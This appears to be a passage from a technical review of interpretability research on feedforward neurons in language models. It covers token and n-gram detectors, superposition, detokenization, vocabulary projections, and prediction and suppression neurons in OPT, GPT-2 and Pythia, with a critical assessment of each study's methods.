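The limit of five tokens applies only to step 1. One detector in layer 10 of the 66B model covers eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself", some presumably too rare to affect whether it reaches 95%. The test uses only whether a neuron fires, so a barely positive activation counts as much as a very large one. A neuron could pass even if its strongest activations are among the 5% of firings that the test ignores.

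OPT's tokenizer puts a begin-of-text token in front of every text. Voita and colleagues leave this token out of the test because it accounts for most of the firings of many neurons. If 5 million tokens are split into stretches of 2,048, the token occurs about 2,400 times. A neuron that fires on it every time, and once each on 100 unrelated words, would score 96% and pass as a detector of the begin-of-text token. Without that token, the neuron's firings are spread over 100 words, so it fails step 1. Such neurons also exist outside OPT. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found 105 neurons for the begin-of-text token.

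### Detectors in the OPT models

The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, or about one neuron in 440. Even if all of them were in the first half of the network and 70% of the neurons there were dead, detectors would make up only 1.5% of the living neurons in that half. Many more neurons pass step 1. In the largest models, a substantial share of the living neurons in the first half have 95% of their firings on one to five tokens, but most of these presumably also depend on context, as the " bank" neuron does.

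The tokens that a single neuron detects are usually variants of one word. A neuron in layer 1 detects " title", " titles", "title" and "Title". One in layer 5 detects four forms of "weather", and one in layer 10 detects seven forms of "school", including " schooling" and the fragment "chool". This is probably because training gives such variants similar embeddings, so input weights that have a large dot product with one variant also have a large dot product with the others.

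Larger models have more detectors, and their distribution over the layers changes with size. In the smaller models, the number per layer rises with depth and then falls. From 13B upwards, the first layer already has many detectors, and the count then rises or falls steadily over three stretches of layers. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models perform more complicated reasoning in more distinct stages. The counts are weak evidence for this, since they concern the recognition of single words and come from one training run per size. Still, something seems to change between 6.7B and 13B. The 13B model has only 25% more neurons per layer, which is hardly enough to explain why its first layer is so different. The 350M model is again an exception.

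The detectors found in GPT-2 are concentrated in lower layers. Gurnee and colleagues used five existing copies of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random starting weights. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in one copy whose activations rise and fall with those of a neuron in each of the others. Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 met their threshold for being "universal". The most common type was the unigram neuron, which responds almost only to one word or word fragment. Most unigram neurons are in the first two layers.

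GPT-2 uses GELU, so the researchers needed a test that doesn't depend on exact zeros. They measured how much of the variance of a neuron's activation a yes/no property of the token explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{no}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property, $\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{no}}$ are the variances of the activation on tokens with and without it, and $\sigma^2$ is the overall variance. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on one word that makes up 1% of the text, and 0 everywhere else. The word then explains all of the variance. If the activation is also 2 on an unrelated word that is equally common, the first word explains only about half. This score falls gradually where the OPT test has a sharp edge, and it gives strong activations more weight than weak ones. It also means that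 one can't compare the number of detectors in GPT-2 with the number in OPT.

### Layers as an ensemble

Each layer of the 66B model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover over 10,000, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. Most of the tokens detected in each layer have no detector in any lower layer. Voita and colleagues conclude that the layers work as an ensemble, with different layers detecting different tokens, so the model covers more tokens than it would if each layer refined the output of the previous one. They compare this with experiments in which researchers dropped or reordered a transformer's layers with little loss in performance.

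However, much the same pattern would appear if each layer's tokens were independent of the other layers' tokens. Suppose each layer detects 1,500 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Any two layers would then share about 45 tokens, and eight layers would cover about 10,800. Even after 10,000 tokens have a detector, 80% of the next layer's tokens would be new. Evidence for a division of labour would therefore require less overlap than chance produces, and the study doesn't make that comparison. The right baseline is also uncertain, because it depends on how many tokens are suitable for a detector. If only 15,000 were suitable and 10,000 of them already had one, only a third of the next layer's tokens would be new by chance, and a large majority of new tokens would be evidence of coordination.

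The 95% cutoff could also make the layers look more different than they are, especially for rare tokens. A token may have a neuron that fires on 96% of its occurrences in one layer and a neuron that fires on 94% in the next, but only the first meets the cutoff. If a token occurs ten times in the data, a neuron has to fire on all ten to reach 95%. A neuron that fires on 97% of occurrences in the long run would miss at least one of the ten about a quarter of the time. A different sample of text would thus move some rare tokens to another layer.

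The detectors' output may also cause the layers to cover different tokens. Most detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them. If a detector in an early layer weakens the trace of " weather" in the residual stream, neurons in later layers have less to respond to. The tokens each layer covers would then depend on what earlier layers had written, so the layers would work in sequence rather than as an ensemble.

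Gurnee and colleagues also found that many unigram neurons in GPT-2 have near-duplicates for the same word in the same model, so the neurons don't seem to divide the labour neatly. A common word like "on" has four tokens, and some duplicates differ in how they respond to each token, or in how they respond when the letters stand alone rather than begin a longer word. The researchers suggest that the neurons serve as an extended embedding, which stores information about a token that doesn't fit into its embedding vector.

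They were surprised by the duplicates, since one neuron with larger output weights could have the same effect as two. Possible explanations include weight decay (a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading work over several neurons) and leftovers from earlier in training. But very few of the neurons have nearly identical weights, which favours two other explanations. The neurons may respond to the same common tokens but different rare ones, or each may make its own errors, so that they are more accurate together. The second explanation also describes an ensemble, but one of neurons doing the same job, whereas in OPT the word refers to layers doing different jobs.

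### Pairs and triples of tokens

The same method works for n-grams, sequences of $n$ tokens. If a neuron fires on the last token of "in New York", then the trigram "in New York" and the bigram "New York" have both triggered it. Voita and colleagues counted how many bigrams and trigrams it takes to cover 95% of each neuron's firings. As with single tokens, the number is lower for neurons in larger models.

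Voita and colleagues also ran the full test on trigrams, with an upper limit of 50 in step 1 and the same 95% rules. Larger models again have more detectors, and each layer covers mostly trigrams that the layers below don't. At 30B, the number of trigrams with a detector jumps, which they take as a sign that larger models can represent new families of features. The token detectors change their pattern at 13B, so the results don't point to a single size at which OPT models change qualitatively.

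The trigram test is much easier to pass than the token test. Most distinct trigrams in a few million tokens of text occur only once, and a neuron that fires on a trigram's only occurrence has a rate of 100% for that trigram. For example, if a neuron fires at 30 unrelated places in 5 million tokens, and each place has a trigram that occurs nowhere else, the neuron passes all three steps and counts as a detector of 30 trigrams. A neuron that detects a single rare word would also pass, because at most 40 trigrams can end in a word that occurs 40 times. The study gives no minimum number of occurrences that would exclude such cases.

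Living neurons in larger models fire less often, which alone may put more of them under the limit of 50 and could explain some of the jump at 30B. One could check this by requiring each trigram to occur at least, say, 20 times, and by testing whether the neuron does not fire when the last token follows other words.

Other studies give independent reasons to expect some n-gram machinery in these models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites the OPT neurons as evidence that transformers still compute n-gram statistics. It also reports that during training, the models' predictions correlate most strongly first with bigram probabilities, then with those of progressively longer n-grams, up to at least five tokens. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies individual weights, rather than neurons, that are both necessary and sufficient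 for predicting the next token from the current one alone. So the mechanism need not consist of whole neurons, even for statistics as simple as bigrams.

### One neuron or several

The best evidence on whether single neurons detect word sequences comes from Pythia. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something quite different separately. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the model's activations whether a compound is present, and limited the number of neurons each probe could use. The comparison text contained each word of the compound alongside other words, so a neuron that merely responded to "security" would predict the compound poorly.

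For each compound, they found many single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from these alternatives. When they tested these neurons on a much wider range of text, the neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and also to the beginning of "International Covenant". In 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". An earlier run on 300 million tokens had not shown this pattern.

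In the OPT test, these neurons would pass step 2 for their compound, because they fire reliably on it, but fail step 3, because they also fire on far too much else. An advantage of the OPT test is that it counts firings on all the text, not just on a hand-picked comparison set. But its 5 million tokens are few by comparison, and it allows up to 5% of firings to be unexplained. A neuron can therefore qualify as a token detector and still respond to hundreds of rare phrases.

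Several such neurons can still detect a sequence together. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security". One also has an activation of 3 on "prime factors", another 3 on "gold medal", and the third 3 on "apple developer". No single neuron identifies "social security", because each is more active on another phrase. But the sum of the three activations is 6 on "social security" and 3 on each of the other phrases, so any threshold between 3 and 6 separates them. A neuron in a later layer can compute such a sum, because all three outputs are in the residual stream and its input weights can respond to the combination. In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to many things but together separate "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

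This way of representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. It suits n-grams well because only one pair of tokens can end at each position. The neurons never have to signal "social security" and "prime factors" at the same time, so the sums don't get mixed up. Superposition also helps because a layer has too few neurons for each pair to have its own. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and even if only a tiny fraction are worth recognising, they far outnumber the neurons in one layer.

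The Pythia researchers also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In an idealised model, neurons that share features need large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that weak partial matches don't activate them. Neurons in Pythia's early layers have both. But the later GPT-2 study found the same combination in its universal neurons, and its researchers read it as typical of neurons that respond to only one thing. Both readings are plausible because any neuron that should stay inactive on most text needs a high threshold, so the weights are poor evidence for either.

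In both OPT and GPT-2, some neurons detect single tokens on their own, or nearly so, and often have duplicates. For word sequences, careful tests in Pythia suggest that sets of neurons do the detecting, rather than single neurons. OPT may differ, since it uses ReLU and reaches much larger sizes, but the method used to count its trigram detectors is too loose to show this. The number of neurons needed to detect compounds in Pythia stayed surprisingly constant from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, while the number of detectors in OPT grew with model size.

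### Joining word pieces in early layers

Tokenizers split rarer words into pieces, so models need to recognise token sequences even to process some single words. Researchers call the reassembly of these pieces detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to early-layer neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Later studies have examined the process in more detail, mostly at the level of whole layers.

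In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream of two Llama models. The probes' accuracy drops sharply within the first layers, even for the current token, but only at the last token of a name or a multi-token word. The researchers suggest that a representation of the whole word overwrites the pieces. They didn't examine neurons, so the study doesn't show whether detectors that push against their trigger tokens cause the drop. The drop is also an unreliable sign of a word. When the researchers used it to list the sequences that Llama 2 7B treats as units, fewer than half were words or names, and the list contained under 2% of the multi-token words in the text.

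Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and checked whether the residual stream at "ing" came to resemble the embedding of "eating". In Llama 2 7B, it did for 85% of words. To test the role of the feedforward blocks, they removed the feedforward outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of layers, and the figure fell to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect. This test is partly circular, since they removed what looked like the word and then measured whether the stream looked like the word. A second experiment avoids this problem by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names were split. The model was right 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% with random outputs removed, and 41% with the outputs that resembled the country's name removed.

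Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and feedforward blocks in twelve models, including OPT 1.3B and 6.7B. They measured how closely the late-layer vector of a split word matches that of the same word as a single token. In Llama 2 7B, the match is close for "po" plus "or" but not for "err" plus "or". These splits share their last piece, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output from the better-matching run into the other closed 53% of the gap between such pairs. For pairs that share their first piece, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feedforward output closed 53%. Attention thus carries information about the first piece to the last, and the feedforward block combines the two.

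Busigin and Pinter also multiplied that feedforward output by factors between 0 and 4. The match improved up to the normal strength and then declined, with no sudden step. They conclude that the block does not look up a word as a discrete entry in a key-value memory. The test seems too weak to show this, because it rescales the output after the neurons have fired, and even a single dedicated neuron's contribution would grow smoothly as the factor rose. To tell whether one neuron or many are responsible, they would need to switch neurons off individually.

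*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) comes closer to the level of neurons. It selects the 0.5% of neurons that respond most to typos in models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. More of these neurons were in layers between about 20% and 40% of the way up when the model still recognized the misspelled word. This study also treats the neurons as a large group, and the comparison doesn't show which of them are needed.

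The comparison across models also affects how far findings from OPT generalise. Two-piece words take until layer 7 of 24, counting from zero, to close 80% of the gap in OPT 1.3B, and until layer 10 of 32 in OPT 6.7B. In the six models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, this takes only until layers 1 to 3. OPT's learned position vectors don't give this access, and all five models with such vectors were slow. Busigin and Pinter suggest that attention in these models first has to work out which token is the previous one, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, OPT's position vectors may partly explain why its n-gram detectors span so many layers, and the first few layers are the place to look for such neurons in Llama and similar models.

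## Reading what a neuron writes by projecting it onto the vocabulary

A record of firings shows which tokens trigger a neuron. Voita and colleagues looked at the neuron's output weights to find out how it affects the prediction. These weights form a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so the model's output matrix can turn them into one number per token. These numbers are the neuron's vocabulary projection, and they show which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers.

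### The projection step by step

1. Take the neuron's output weights $w^{\text{out}}_i$.
2. Compute their dot product with the output-matrix column $u_t$ of every token $t$. This gives one score per token, $s_t = u_t \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i$.
3. Sort the tokens by score and read both ends of the list.
4. For the effect on a particular text, multiply every score by the neuron's activation there.

The first three steps need only the weights, so one can carry them out without running the model on any text.

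Neuron A from the earlier tea-and-milk example has output weights $(0, -1)$. The column for "tea" is $(1, 1)$ and the column for "milk" is $(1, -1)$. We add a third token, "cup", with the column $(1, 0)$. The neuron's projection is $-1$ for "tea", $+1$ for "milk" and 0 for "cup". Before the neuron adds anything, the stream vector $(3, 1)$ gives scores of 4 for "tea", 2 for "milk" and 3 for "cup". The table shows the probabilities at different activations.

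| Activation | Scores (tea, milk, cup) | Tea | Milk | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5, 1, 3 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| 0 | 4, 2, 3 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% |

The size of the activation determines how far the scores move, and its sign determines the direction. A negative activation, which GELU and gated neurons allow, reverses the list, so the neuron now promotes "tea".

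The score of "cup" never changes, yet its probability rises to 33% and then falls again. This is because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If $p_t$ is the current probability of token $t$ and $a$ is the activation, then

$$\frac{d \ln p_t}{d a} = s_t - \sum_v p_v s_v .$$

A token gains probability if its score is above the average of all tokens' scores, weighted by their current probabilities. At an activation of 0, the model gives "tea" most of the probability, which puts the average at $-0.58$, so "cup" gains probability. A negative score therefore doesn't always mean a lower probability. Gurnee and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by centring the output matrix first, which removes anything a neuron adds equally to all tokens.

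### Feedforward layers as key-value memories

Geva and colleagues projected neurons in this way in the study that described feedforward layers as key-value memories. The term comes from an older network component that stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. The component compares the input with every key, applies softmax to the results, and uses the resulting coefficients to average the values. A feedforward block has almost the same formula, with input weights as keys and output weights as values, but it uses ReLU instead of softmax. The coefficients then don't have to add up to one, so hundreds of neurons can contribute strongly at once.

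The researchers examined what the keys and values of a real model contain, because a similar formula alone doesn't make the block a memory. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 ReLU neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles.

For the keys, they sampled ten neurons per layer, 160 in all, and computed each neuron's activation at every position in the training sentences. Graduate students in language processing then examined the 25 passages that activated each neuron most strongly and described any pattern that occurred in at least three. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as ending in the same word. In higher layers, patterns based on topic were more common, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. The students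 saw only the passages with the strongest activations, so their labels may not describe a neuron's weaker activations.

The researchers compared the top token of each value vector's projection with the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11 onward, reaching 3.5%. A random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 268,000 words would match 0.0004% of the time.

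That baseline is too easy to beat because some words are far more common than others. If every neuron's top token were "the", about one in twenty would match the next word. A fairer baseline would compare each neuron's top token with the next word in another neuron's strongest example.

Better evidence comes from a follow-up test of the 100 neurons whose projections put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, at least one of the 50 strongest examples continued with the neuron's top token, and for some neurons, nearly all did. One neuron in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and 92% of its 50 strongest examples continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". The word is much too rare for this to be chance. At the low end, the figure was 4% for a neuron whose top token is "jail".

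Even when a neuron's list predicts the next word well, it usually doesn't determine the layer's output. The researchers projected the output of each whole feedforward block on 4,000 passages and found its top token. In every layer, this token differed from every neuron's top token at least about 68% of the time. The exceptions were mostly easy predictions, and in 60% of them the word was a common one such as "the" or "of". Adding neurons' scores often produces a new top token. If one neuron's scores for three tokens are $(3, 2, 0)$ and another's are $(0, 2, 3)$, the total is $(3, 4, 3)$, so the top token is one that neither neuron ranked first.

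Similarly, when adding a block's output to the stream changed the stream's top token, the new one was usually a third token and rarely the block's own top token. Geva and colleagues conjectured that a block may "veto" the stream's top token, allowing another to replace it.

### From next words to concepts

A neuron's top tokens can form a meaningful list even if the first of them seldom comes next. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, therefore looked for concepts shared by the top 30 tokens. They distinguish a token's static score $s_t$, which is fixed by the weights, from the dynamic coefficient $a$, which is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by $e^{a s_t}$. In the toy example, an activation of 2 multiplies the unnormalised probability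 of "milk" by 7.4 and divides that of "tea" by 7.4.

Graduate students again did the labelling, this time without seeing any text, and looked for patterns that covered at least four of the 30 tokens. The neurons came from the same 16-layer model and from the smallest GPT-2. For comparison, the students also labelled lists from random vectors and from the outputs of whole blocks.

| What the researchers projected | Tokens that fit a concept, 16-layer model | Tokens that fit a concept, GPT-2 |
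|---|---|---|
| Output weights of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and spread | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole blocks | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures for neurons and whole blocks exclude lists of punctuation and very common words. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Concepts like this appeared in all layers, including the lower ones, where the top tokens rarely matched the next word. The outputs of whole blocks were no easier to read than random vectors, so there is good reason to project neurons one at a time.

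People found a pattern for about a fifth of the tokens even in lists made from random vectors, which have no meaning. In the 16-layer model, all of these patterns were groups of names, which make up much of its vocabulary. A few related words near the top of a list are therefore weak evidence, especially if someone picked the neuron because its list looked coherent.

The researchers also tested whether the lists predict what neurons do. In a GPT-2 model, they chose ten neurons whose lists had words such as "safe" and "thank" near the top, and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so its predictions got somewhat worse. Using ten neurons selected with an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7%, so the result depends on choosing the neurons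 carefully.

The title's claim about promotion comes from another experiment. The researchers compared layers where the model's final prediction took the lead and kept it with layers where the leading token lost its place. In each layer, they examined the ten neurons that added the longest vectors. In a 24-layer GPT-2, a token taking the lead received an average score of 1.3 from these neurons, and 8.5 from the most favourable one. A token losing the lead received 0.1 on average, so it apparently lost because other tokens overtook it, not because these neurons pushed it down.

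This conclusion has two weaknesses. The ten neurons typically accounted for only about 5% of the total length of all the contributions, so the rest might behave differently. Also, some neurons in the last few layers pushed the leading token down hard. The researchers traced the extreme scores to small groups of neurons that mostly promote either rare or very common tokens. They suggested that those promoting rare tokens leave the ranking of the likely candidates unchanged.

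### Reading the bottom of the list

Voita and colleagues point out that earlier work had interpreted neurons only by the tokens they promote, and also look at the tokens with the lowest scores. Two token detectors from the 66B model illustrate the difference.

| Detected word | Layer | Highest scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "weather" | 5 | " patterns" 0.11, " conditions" 0.10, " pattern" 0.10 | " weather" −0.07, " Weather" −0.07, "Weather" −0.07 |
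| "school" | 10 | "girl" 0.10, "boy" 0.09, "House" 0.09, " district" 0.09 | " School" −0.15, " SCHOOL" −0.15, "School" −0.14 |

The high-scoring tokens fit the key-value view, in which neurons store likely continuations. " patterns" and " conditions" often follow " weather". "girl" and "boy" have no space in front, so they turn "school" into "schoolgirl" and "schoolboy", whereas " district" starts a new word. But the bottom of each list contains the tokens that trigger the neuron, so a single addition to the residual stream raises the scores of tokens that may come next and lowers the score of the current token. Most of OPT's token detectors suppress their triggers in this way.

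The scores apply to an activation of 1. At an activation of 5, the "weather" neuron would raise the score of " patterns" by 0.55 and lower that of " weather" by 0.35. Ignoring normalisation and the 59 layers that follow, this would multiply the odds of " patterns" against " weather" by about 2.5.

Two word fragments with no obvious connection to "weather", "bart" and "antry", score $-0.08$ for the "weather" neuron, lower than any form of the word. Every vector has a highest and a lowest score, so an extreme position on the list alone doesn't show that a token matters to the neuron's function.

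### Neurons that recur across training runs

OPT 66B has 2.4 million of these lists, too many to read by hand. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a way to sort such lists automatically, starting with those of universal neurons, which have a close match in the other copies of the model. To measure the match, they found a neuron's best correlation in each of the other four copies, averaged the four values, and subtracted the same average computed after randomly rotating those copies' activations. The rotation keeps the information in a layer but mixes its neurons together, so the difference shows how much of the match depends on individual neurons.

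Neurons with a difference above 0.5 counted as universal. They made up 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. So in each model, fewer than one neuron in twenty has a close counterpart in every other run, even though the runs share the same design and training text.

The percentage of neurons that count as universal depends on the cutoff. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared pairs of GPT-2 small models at several points in training. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons were universal with a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. A quarter of the way through, 4.7% were universal with a cutoff of 0.5. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

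They also found that switching off all universal neurons changed the predictions greatly, and that the ones in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Switching off all the other neurons reportedly changed very little. If so, GPT-2 small can do without about 94% of its feedforward neurons, which is hard to believe. Someone should repeat the comparison with equal numbers of neurons before anyone relies on it.

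### Promotion, suppression and partition

In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, almost all universal neurons have projections of one of three types.

- Prediction neurons raise a coherent set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. One raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- Suppression neurons lower such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
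- Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

Two statistics distinguish these types without anyone reading the words. Let $\mu$ be the mean of a neuron's scores over the whole vocabulary and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Then

$$\text{skew} = \operatorname{mean}\left[\left(\frac{s_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \operatorname{mean}\left[\left(\frac{s_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3 .$$

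Skew is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis is large if a few extreme scores account for most of the variation. Subtracting 3 makes it zero for a normal distribution, though some researchers skip this step. The table gives the values for invented neurons and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
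| Bell curve with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 95 |
| −1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 95 |
| +1 for 500 tokens, −1 for 500 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| +1 for 10 tokens, −1 for 10, 0 for the rest | 0.02 | 0 | 47 |

The second row is a prediction neuron and the third is a suppression neuron. Both have high kurtosis, and skew distinguishes them. The partition neuron in the fourth row stands out by its variance. The last row resembles OPT's "school" detector, which raises some tokens and lowers others. The kurtosis in this row is high but the skew is zero, so skew can't classify the neuron as prediction or suppression. In a real neuron of this kind, the label would depend on which end of the list happened to be slightly more extreme.

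Skew has another problem in gated models, because the sign flip that leaves a gated neuron's output unchanged reverses its skew. A gated neuron with positive skew may therefore suppress tokens when its activation is negative, so one has to record the activation's sign before calling the neuron a prediction neuron.

#### Where each type sits

Prediction neurons appear about halfway through GPT-2 medium and become more common with each layer, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five copies of the model, and a similar one in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They don't show separately how partition neurons are distributed by depth, but partition neurons are among the types that make up nearly all universal neurons in the later layers.

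*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports the same order in 11 models, with prediction neurons appearing from around the midpoint and more suppression neurons near the end. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons per layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. In OLMo-7B, a gated model, Gerstner and Schütze found that both types tend to be in the last layers.

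*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) extends the count of these neurons to models that pass the stream through the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, the neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once. In one model, Ouro, some are in the repeated block, so the same neuron can act on the next-word candidates in every pass.

Surprisingly, the neurons that suppress year tokens are much more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. Several prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens could then work as an ensemble, as the duplicate unigram neurons may do. On this basis they revise the 2022 conclusion that feedforward layers work by promotion. In their account, late layers both promote and suppress, and the suppression near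 the end sharpens or corrects a prediction already in place. This fits well with the "veto" that Geva and colleagues had conjectured.

#### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

High kurtosis may also help to find neurons that represent a single concept. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) took neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts and compared their kurtosis with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron was at the 90th percentile in Llama 2 7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. How the neurons were chosen partly explains this result, since a clear vocabulary projection is one of the things that made them recognisable as concept neurons.

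In OLMo 2 7B, kurtosis was close to zero before training, as expected with random weights. It rose sharply early in training and ended up highest in the middle and last layers. Training thus aligns many neurons with small sets of tokens, though much less so in the early layers. The researchers also use kurtosis to split a single neuron's weights into several concepts.

### Where the reading fails

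A vocabulary projection captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream and the output matrix. It gives this effect exactly, apart from normalisation. The neuron can also affect the output indirectly, because every later layer takes the residual stream as input, and the projection leaves out these indirect effects.

#### Early layers and separate embeddings

Neurons in the last layer can affect the output only by the direct route, but this route may be the least important one for neurons near the bottom, because what they write can serve mainly as input to later layers. Geva and colleagues called their assumption that all layers share the output's coordinates naive, and suggested it as a possible reason why top tokens and next words didn't match in layers 1 to 10. So a meaningless list in an early layer isn't evidence that the neuron is useless. The 2022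 study did find concepts in early layers, but a readable list there doesn't show that the neuron affects the final prediction through those words.

The interpretation of a projection also depends on whether the model uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. GPT-2 and OPT have tied embeddings, so a token's input embedding is also its column in the output matrix. The residual stream at " weather" therefore starts with a vector that also represents the prediction " weather", and the projection of an early neuron can reveal information about the current token.

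In models with untied embeddings, a token's input embedding and output column differ. Suppose "tea" has the input embedding $(1, 0)$ and the output column $(0, 1)$. A neuron that adds $(-1, 0)$ removes the trace of the input token, but its vocabulary score for "tea" is 0. To see the effect, we would have to multiply the neuron's output weights by the input embeddings instead.

Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers to suit each model's embeddings. In Gemma 2 2B, which has tied embeddings, they examined layers 4 and 18. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has untied embeddings, they used layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream is closer to the output's coordinates. Untied embeddings are less of a problem for late neurons. Gurnee and colleagues checked Pythia to make sure the pattern of prediction and suppression neurons wasn't a by-product of GPT-2's tied embeddings.

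#### Normalisation

The final normalisation shrinks a neuron's contribution by an amount that depends on everything in the stream. If the rest of the stream is twice as large, the same addition from a neuron has about half the effect on the scores. Comparing scores within a neuron's list is therefore safer than comparing the neuron's strength on two different texts.

Normalisation also multiplies each dimension by a learned scale, which can change the order of the list. Suppose a neuron has output weights $(1, 1)$, and two tokens have the columns $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in the output matrix. The first token scores 2 and the second 1. With learned scales of 0.2 and 1, the scores become 0.4 and 1, so the second token ranks higher. Multiplying the scales into the output matrix before projecting corrects this.

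Geva and colleagues checked how much normalisation matters in GPT-2 by comparing each neuron's top 30 tokens with and without it. On average, 64.5% of the distinct tokens across the two lists appeared on both, or about 23 or 24 out of 30, so the same concepts usually appear on both lists. But they normalised each neuron's output weights separately, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream. The check shows that the lists are fairly stable, but not how strongly a neuron affects the scores.

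The output matrix can also distort a list, because a token with an unusually long column gets extreme scores from many neurons, whatever their function. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by using the cosine between the neuron's output vector and the token's column, which ignores their lengths. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude known "glitch tokens", which were so rare in training that their vectors remained abnormal.

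#### Later layers that cancel the effect

In the toy example, neuron A changes the stream from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, -1)$, which puts "milk" ahead of "tea". Suppose a later layer has a neuron with input weights $(0, -1)$ and output weights $(0, 1.5)$. It would have been inactive on the original stream, but on the changed one its activation is 1, so the stream becomes $(3, -1) + (0, 1.5) = (3, 0.5)$. The scores are now 3.5 for "tea" and 2.5 for "milk". Neuron A's projection is still correct for what it added, but the later neuron has cancelled three quarters of the effect, and "tea" again scores higher.

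Suppression neurons in late layers make such cancellation likely in real models. Gurnee and colleagues link them to self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate for a component that researchers have switched off. In the toy example, switching off neuron A also turns off the neuron that opposes it, so each score changes by only 0.5 instead of the 2 expected from the projection.

A neuron can also have a large effect on words that are nowhere near the top of its own list, if its output activates a neuron in a later layer that strongly promotes those words. Measuring the total effect requires changing the neuron's activation, running the rest of the model and comparing the predictions.

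## Testing whether neurons remove what they detect

Over 80% of OPT's token detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens that trigger them. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly deletes the identity of the current token. They believe these detectors are the first known mechanism that specialises in removing information from the residual stream. Their claim is about what happens while the model processes text, but their evidence is the sign of a dot product between weights. Researchers have since measured similar signs for every neuron in a model and, in a few cases, changed the weights to see the effect.

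### Two ways to lose a token

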